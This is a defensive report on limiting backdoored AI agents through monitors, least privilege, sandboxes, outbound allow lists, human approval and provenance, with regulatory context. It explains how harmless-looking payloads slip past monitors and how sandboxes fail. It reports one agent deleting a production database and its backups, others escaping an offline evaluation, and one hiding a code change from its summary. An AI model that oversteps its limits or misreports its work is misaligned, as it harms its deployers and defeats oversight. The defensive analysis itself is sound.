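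This payload was absent from the classifier's training data, which counts in the monitor's favour. But the researchers had defined "critical" to include calls that steal credentials or contact an attacker's server, so the payload was typical of a class the classifier had been trained to recognise. The false-positive rate is better supported because the legitimate calls included thousands of different commands. Those calls came from synthetic conversations about software work, though, and an agent that manages servers or customer accounts could produce more or fewer false alarms.

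The judge's accuracy can also vary with its settings. In an earlier test with more random output, detection was lower, at 73 percent, and false alarms were higher, at 29 percent. Its explanations aren't dependable either. In one case the recommended judge correctly blocked a malicious call but cited a destination that appeared only in its own instructions. A person who reviews the alarms should therefore read the call itself.

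General-purpose guardrail models did much worse in the same role. Boisvert and colleagues tested two, LlamaFirewall and Granite Guardian, which read the agent's observations and actions and stopped the task if they found anything harmful. On tau-Bench with environment poisoning, the attack still succeeded every time. On the web tasks, LlamaFirewall lowered the attack's success rate only from 92 to 85 percent, and Granite Guardian didn't lower it. The contrast suggests that a monitor needs training on tool calls. However, the two experiments used different payloads, so they aren't directly comparable.

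### What a false-positive rate of 1.73 percent means

A low false-positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms if harmful calls are rare. Let $r$ be the share of calls that are harmful, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-positive rate. The chance that a flagged call is harmful is:

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{d\,r}{d\,r + f\,(1-r)}$$

Suppose one call in 10,000 is harmful and the monitor catches it. The other 9,999 calls produce $9{,}999 \times 0.0173 \approx 173$ false alarms, so one alarm in 174, or about 0.6 percent, is real. If a person spends a minute on each alarm, reviewing them all takes almost three hours. With GPT-5 nano as the judge, there would be 67 false alarms, and with the classifier alone, about 1,635.

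The alarm still raises the odds that a call is harmful from 1 in 9,999 to 1 in 173, but a reviewer who has dismissed a hundred false alarms may well dismiss a real one.

False alarms also interrupt legitimate tasks. If an agent makes 50 tool calls in a task and false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.9827^{50}$, or 58 percent. A task with a false alarm would stop needlessly unless the software can continue without the blocked call.

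The assumption of one harmful call in 10,000 suits a backdoor with a rare trigger, but not the one the researchers built. Once the trigger year arrives, their agent makes a malicious call on nearly every request. A firm whose agents make 10,000 calls a day would normally get about 173 alarms a day and might suddenly get several thousand. It could see that something had changed without judging any single alarm correctly. Deployers should therefore track the number of alarms over time, especially after changes to the date, the model or the available tools.

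### Whether a call can be judged without context

Pallakonda and colleagues argue that poisoning an agent takes few resources but so does monitoring its behavior, while Boisvert and colleagues argue that an action alone rarely shows whether it is malicious. They disagree less than it seems, and the data from the monitor help show where they differ.

Monitoring takes little compute. The classifier runs in about 29 milliseconds per call on an ordinary processor and needs no access to the agent's weights. Unlike methods that inspect only the model, it works whether the harmful call comes from the weights, a poisoned memory or a malicious skill, as long as the harm passes through a tool call visible to the monitor.

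But the classifier, which has no access to context, produced 1,116 false alarms on the 6,826 legitimate calls. Some were mistakes about harmless diagnostic commands. Others involved commands that schedule jobs, delete files or change permissions, which both administrators and attackers have good reason to run. One legitimate call scored as more dangerous than every malicious call, so no threshold could have separated the two groups completely. Reading the conversation removed about nine in ten of these false alarms. The monitor's own results therefore support Boisvert and colleagues on this point.

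Context mattered less for catching the payload because sending credentials to an outside address looks dangerous in almost any conversation. Many payloads in other experiments, such as a search for Adidas sneakers, a payment to a supplier's latest account number or a call to a translation service, would look safe to most classifiers and so would never reach the judge under the recommended setup. Sending the judge every call would take more time and produce more false alarms. Even then, the judge might approve the payment, because the conversation would contain the false account number from the agent's memory. To catch it, the judge would need the supplier's real details from a source the attacker hasn't altered.

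Watching an agent's actions takes little effort when a single call reveals the harm, and more effort the further the evidence is from that call. For the biased shopping agent, the evidence is in other customers' orders. The clean agent in Yang and colleagues' test bought Adidas in 9 percent of cases. If that rate holds in general, the chance that a clean agent picks Adidas for five customers in a row is $0.09^5$, or about 1 in 170,000. A deployer who compares customers' orders could therefore notice the bias after very few, even allowing for hundreds of other patterns that might look odd by chance. The comparison wouldn't show whether an attacker had planted the preference or the agent had picked it up from unbalanced training data, but in either case the deployer would know that the agent wasn't choosing on the customer's behalf.

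## Limiting what a backdoored agent can do

Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers who developed Lazarus, pointed out to Help Net Security that no scan can prove a model has no backdoor, although he expects audits to catch edits like his own. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that the most capable AI agents can spot unusual edits in a model's weights. But the company gave no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs for such audits, as Kevin Kirkwood of Exabeam told ITPro.

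A deployer can still limit the damage. Roughly:

$$\text{expected loss} = p \times D$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the agent has a backdoor and something triggers it, and $D$ is the damage the payload can do. Nobody can measure $p$ well. $D$ is easier to estimate because it depends on how much access the deployer gives the agent to accounts, files and networks.

Limits only work if the agent can't override them. A system message that forbids emailing strangers is no protection, since a backdoored model may ignore it. MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026) reports that Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal therefore advised US agencies to put controls outside both the agent and the model.

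### Permissions and credentials

The basic rule is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only once, at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The logs look normal because they show a trusted agent at work. An attacker with a backdoor in the agent's model could do the same without taking over a tool.

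Many agents run with their user's access, which is convenient because missing permissions don't interrupt their work. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said at an event covered by MeriTalk that he wouldn't give an agent his own privileges. Narrowing access takes work because someone has to find out what each task needs, and the agent will sometimes stop when it needs access that person didn't foresee.

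Broad access can increase the damage a backdoored agent does. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes an incident in May at PocketOS, which makes software for car businesses. An agent ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted a whole production database and its backups. According to the chief executive, the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking. There was no sign of a backdoor, but a backdoor payload that deletes files would have had the same permission. The company could have restored the database if the agent's account had had no access to the backups.

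Least privilege can't prevent harm that a backdoored agent can do with only the access its task requires. A shopping agent has to be able to buy sneakers, so it can also buy the attacker's brand. A spending limit caps the loss on each purchase but doesn't stop the agent from favoring that brand.

Credentials, such as passwords and access keys, need separate limits because an attacker can use a stolen one without the agent. The agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job is finished. In a case from October 2026, OpenCode told some users of its hosted service that their keys to AI providers had leaked, according to Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, which relays an article sponsored by the identity-security company BeyondTrust. Users reported unauthorised charges of up to 1,700 dollars in one night. Only the account holder, who might not know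 about the leak, could cancel a key through the provider that issued it. Keys that expired after an hour would have given a thief at most an hour to use each one.

Making credentials expire does little to stop misuse by the agent itself, because the software issues a new credential for each job and the payload runs during a job. It is safer to keep the credential where the agent can't read it. The agent writes a request, and a separate program adds the credential and sends the request. This would have defeated the payload in Pallakonda and colleagues' experiment, since the agent couldn't have uploaded a credential it couldn't read. The agent could still ask the separate program to do something harmful. This setup is also awkward for coding agents, which run ordinary programs that normally read credentials from the same machine.

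### Isolation and outbound traffic

A sandbox is a closed-off environment in which the agent's commands can reach only certain files and programs. If a payload deletes everything it can find, the deployer loses only the contents of the sandbox and can start a new one. But many useful tasks involve things outside the sandbox. An agent that repairs a live server needs access to that server, and each such exception makes the sandbox less protective.

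Whether an agent runs in a sandbox can depend on the product. Li and colleagues note that the same skill runs in isolation on Anthropic's online service but with the user's full local privileges in Claude Code, which now offers isolation as an option. They also point out that a skill doesn't have to declare what access it needs, so neither the user nor an auditing tool can tell whether a given sandbox is strict enough.

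Sandboxes can fail too. Lebanon24 reports that agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, during a security evaluation that should have had no internet connection. Those agents found their own way out, which takes more skill than a backdoor needs to run a fixed command. A short payload written in advance will often fail in a sandbox that its author didn't expect. But if the payload can connect to the attacker, the attacker can study the sandbox and adapt.

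This is one reason to restrict outbound traffic as well. The strictest practical version is an allow list, which blocks every destination the deployer hasn't approved. It would probably have stopped both the credential upload and the Lazarus demonstration, in which the agent had to download a script from outside. But an allow list prevents the agent from searching the open web, and someone has to keep the list up to date. It also fails if the attacker can receive data through an approved site, such as a code-sharing service where anyone can open an account.

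Neither measure protects the agent's finished work. In NVIDIA's test of Codex, the agent had no internet access, but a tampered component still led it to alter a program and leave the change out of its summary. The altered code causes harm when the developer runs it outside the sandbox.

Experimental evidence is limited for safeguards of all kinds. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 cases in which a source linked a safeguard to a particular attack, but only 278 in which the safeguard had been directly assessed against that attack, and strong protection was uncommon. This gap in evidence matters less for a blocked network connection than for a filter that must recognise malicious text, because the block works the same way whatever the model writes. The main uncertainty is whether the block is configured correctly and covers every route out.

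### An agent with customer records and email

Suppose a company has 50,000 customer records and uses an agent to answer complaints by email. To leak records, the agent must be able to read them and send information somewhere the attacker can see it. Removing either ability prevents the leak but also stops the agent from doing some of its work. In the table, email is the agent's only connection to the outside.

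| What the agent can do | Can it leak records to an attacker? | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Read any record and email anyone | Yes, possibly all 50,000 | Nothing |
| Read any record but send nothing | No | Staff have to send the replies |
| Read no records but email anyone | No, but it can send fraudulent messages in the company's name | Replies can't use the customer's details |
| Read any record and email only the customer who complained | Yes, if the attacker is a customer | The agent can't write to couriers or suppliers |
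| Read only that customer's record and email only that customer | No, if nothing carries over between complaints | The agent also can't look for similar cases |
| Read any record and email anyone after a person approves | Yes, if the person approves the wrong message | Staff time and slower replies |

The fourth arrangement can leak data even though the agent can write only to real customers. An attacker can become a customer and send a complaint that contains the trigger, and the agent can then put other people's records in its reply.

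The fifth arrangement prevents this and still lets the agent answer most complaints, so it is probably the best choice for routine work. For this to work, the software has to select the record and look up the email address, because an agent that could do either might choose another customer. The agent also mustn't be able to change the address on file. If the agent keeps a memory, each complaint needs a separate one, because otherwise the agent could save one customer's details and send them to the attacker while handling the next complaint.

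Splitting the work between an agent that reads records and one that sends email helps limit leaks if the first agent can pass on only a choice from a fixed list, such as "refund approved", and the software fills in the rest. If the first agent can pass any text to the second, the two together can leak as much as a single agent with both abilities.

The answers in the table also change if the agent has a web browser, because a request for a web page can carry data to whoever runs the site. A deployer has to check the agent's tools together, since two tools that are safe separately can allow a leak when combined.

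If the company must give the agent wide access, it can limit how fast the agent uses that access. If the agent can open 20 records an hour and someone notices the problem after eight hours, it can have leaked at most 160 records. The limit would also delay replies on a day with unusually many complaints.

### Human approval

Approval is the most flexible of these limits, because a person can allow an unusual action when there is a good reason for it. But the person has to read the request and recognise the harm. If a reviewer reads a share $r$ of requests and recognises a harmful one with probability $s$ after reading it, the chance that a harmful request gets through is:

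$$P(\text{approved}) = 1 - rs$$

A reviewer who reads half of the requests, recognises four in five of the harmful ones they read, and approves everything they don't read would approve 60 percent of the harmful requests.

A deployer can't determine $r$ from usage data, such as the 93 percent acceptance rate for Claude Code's permission prompts. They could estimate $r$ and $s$ together by inserting test requests that a careful reviewer should refuse and counting how many get through.

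Coding agents seem to request more commands than most people could read. According to BeyondTrust figures reported by Lebanon24, coding agents requested about 1.28 million commands in four weeks in response to some 132,000 user requests, or nearly ten commands per request. Reviewing every command for 15 seconds would take more than 5,300 hours, or full-time work for about 33 people over the same period. If only one command in a hundred needed approval, reviewers could spend a minute on each and finish in about 213 hours.

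The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend requiring human approval for actions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. They want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions these are. A backdoored agent could otherwise classify its own payload as routine. The approval screen should also show the actual recipient and contents of a message, taken from the tool call, because a description written by the agent could present data theft as a backup.

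US officials disagree about how much human involvement is realistic. At the event that MeriTalk covered, Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection said that a human must always be involved. Rojas doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step after cutbacks, and preferred restricted privileges with continuous monitoring. Rojas's approach is better suited to the volume of routine actions, provided that the restrictions are tight. Phogat's rule is practical for a few irreversible actions a day.

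### What provenance proves

Provenance is the record of where a model came from and what has happened to it since. A hash shows whether a file has changed, but an attacker who replaces the file may be able to replace a hash published next to it. A digital signature solves this problem. The publisher computes the hash $H(W)$ of the weights $W$ and signs it with a secret key $sk$:

$$\sigma = \text{Sign}_{sk}(H(W))$$

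Anyone who downloads weights $W'$ can compute $H(W')$ and check it against the signature $\sigma$ using the publisher's public key. In practice, the check succeeds only if $W'$ is identical to $W$ and whoever signed it had the secret key.

If someone makes a Lazarus edit to the file after the publisher signs it, signature verification fails. But like a plain hash, a signature can't reveal a backdoor that was in the model before signing, and a dishonest publisher can sign a backdoored model.

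A component inventory lists an agent's parts and their versions, and should include the base model, adapters, skills and tool servers. It lets a company quickly check whether it uses a part that has turned out to be malicious, but it can't show that any part is harmless. The six agencies recommend inventories, a list of approved tools and versions, and attestation, which is cryptographic proof that an agent is running the expected code. None of these measures helps much with a tool that runs on someone else's server.

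Microsoft is adopting some of these measures on Foundry, its platform for AI models. According to *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026), they include checks on a model's origin and a rule that admits only trusted publishers, and the company is working on signatures. Provenance also helps with detection, because an auditor must know which model is the original before comparing weights against it.

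### Open and closed models

A deployer who downloads open weights can scan them, check their signature, keep the same version for years and run the agent on a network with no outside connection, but a customer who rents a closed model can't do any of this. Microsoft's scanner, for example, needs access to the weights. The customer has to trust the vendor to train the model safely, protect the weights from tampering and deliver the model it promised.

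Being able to inspect a model is less useful to deployers who lack the skills or time to do it, and most will rely on other people's inspections. This works reasonably well for a popular original release, because thousands of people run exactly the same file and any of them can report a problem. But a modified copy with a few hundred downloads may never get an independent check.

The vendor of a closed model usually controls the whole training process and can replace a faulty model for all customers at once. But the vendor can also replace a good model without customers noticing, and an employee or intruder who alters the stored weights would affect every customer.

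A deployer without specialists therefore needs much the same kind of trust to use an unmodified open model from a well-known laboratory as to use a closed model from a similar company. With the open model, outsiders might discover that the trust was misplaced. An open model that a stranger has modified is the riskiest of the three unless someone can examine it.

Limits on access are useful in either case, because they apply to tool calls and network traffic and do not require the weights. But if the vendor hosts the entire agent, including the software that executes its tool calls, the customer can restrict only the accounts and data they connect to it.

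### Who is expected to act

Most official advice on agents is voluntary. The six agencies published their guidance on 1 May 2026, according to CISA, and divided it among the developers who build agents, the vendors who sell them and the operators who run them. Operators are responsible for much of the continuing work, including monitoring, approvals and control of privileges. The agencies also advise organisations to consider whether a simpler solution would do, and to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data, which would rule out giving an agent customer records. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), kept this advice when it was updated in September.

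*NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called in August for similar controls, namely sandboxes, oversight and tight access limits. The six agencies also refer readers to a list of the top ten risks for agentic applications from OWASP, which publishes security advice for software developers.

*US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes ten voluntary practices, from preparation to reporting, that NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published in October 2026 for incidents with rogue agents. The practices apply to significant actions that neither the operator nor an adversary directed. Lebanon24 reports that this definition excludes actions caused by prompt injection or a backdoored model.

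The exclusion sensibly separates attacks from an agent's own misbehaviour, but it is hard to apply during an incident. Someone who discovers that an agent has sent out customer records will rarely know the cause on the first day. They will know which credentials the agent used and what it did, if the logs are intact. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the document leaves victims exposed. Some of the document's practices are still useful against backdoors, particularly keeping logs that the agent can't alter and recording the actions that the software blocked.

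Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used to select job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model poisoning. The Act describes model poisoning as manipulation of pre-trained components used in training. The rule is binding but not yet in force for high-risk systems. It applies to the provider, the party that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name. Deployers have narrower duties, such as following the provider's instructions and assigning competent people to oversee the system.

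The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Even then, an agent that shops for sneakers or repairs ordinary software will usually not count as high-risk. Its deployer will probably have to settle in a contract who checks the model, who keeps the logs and who pays if a backdoor causes a loss.
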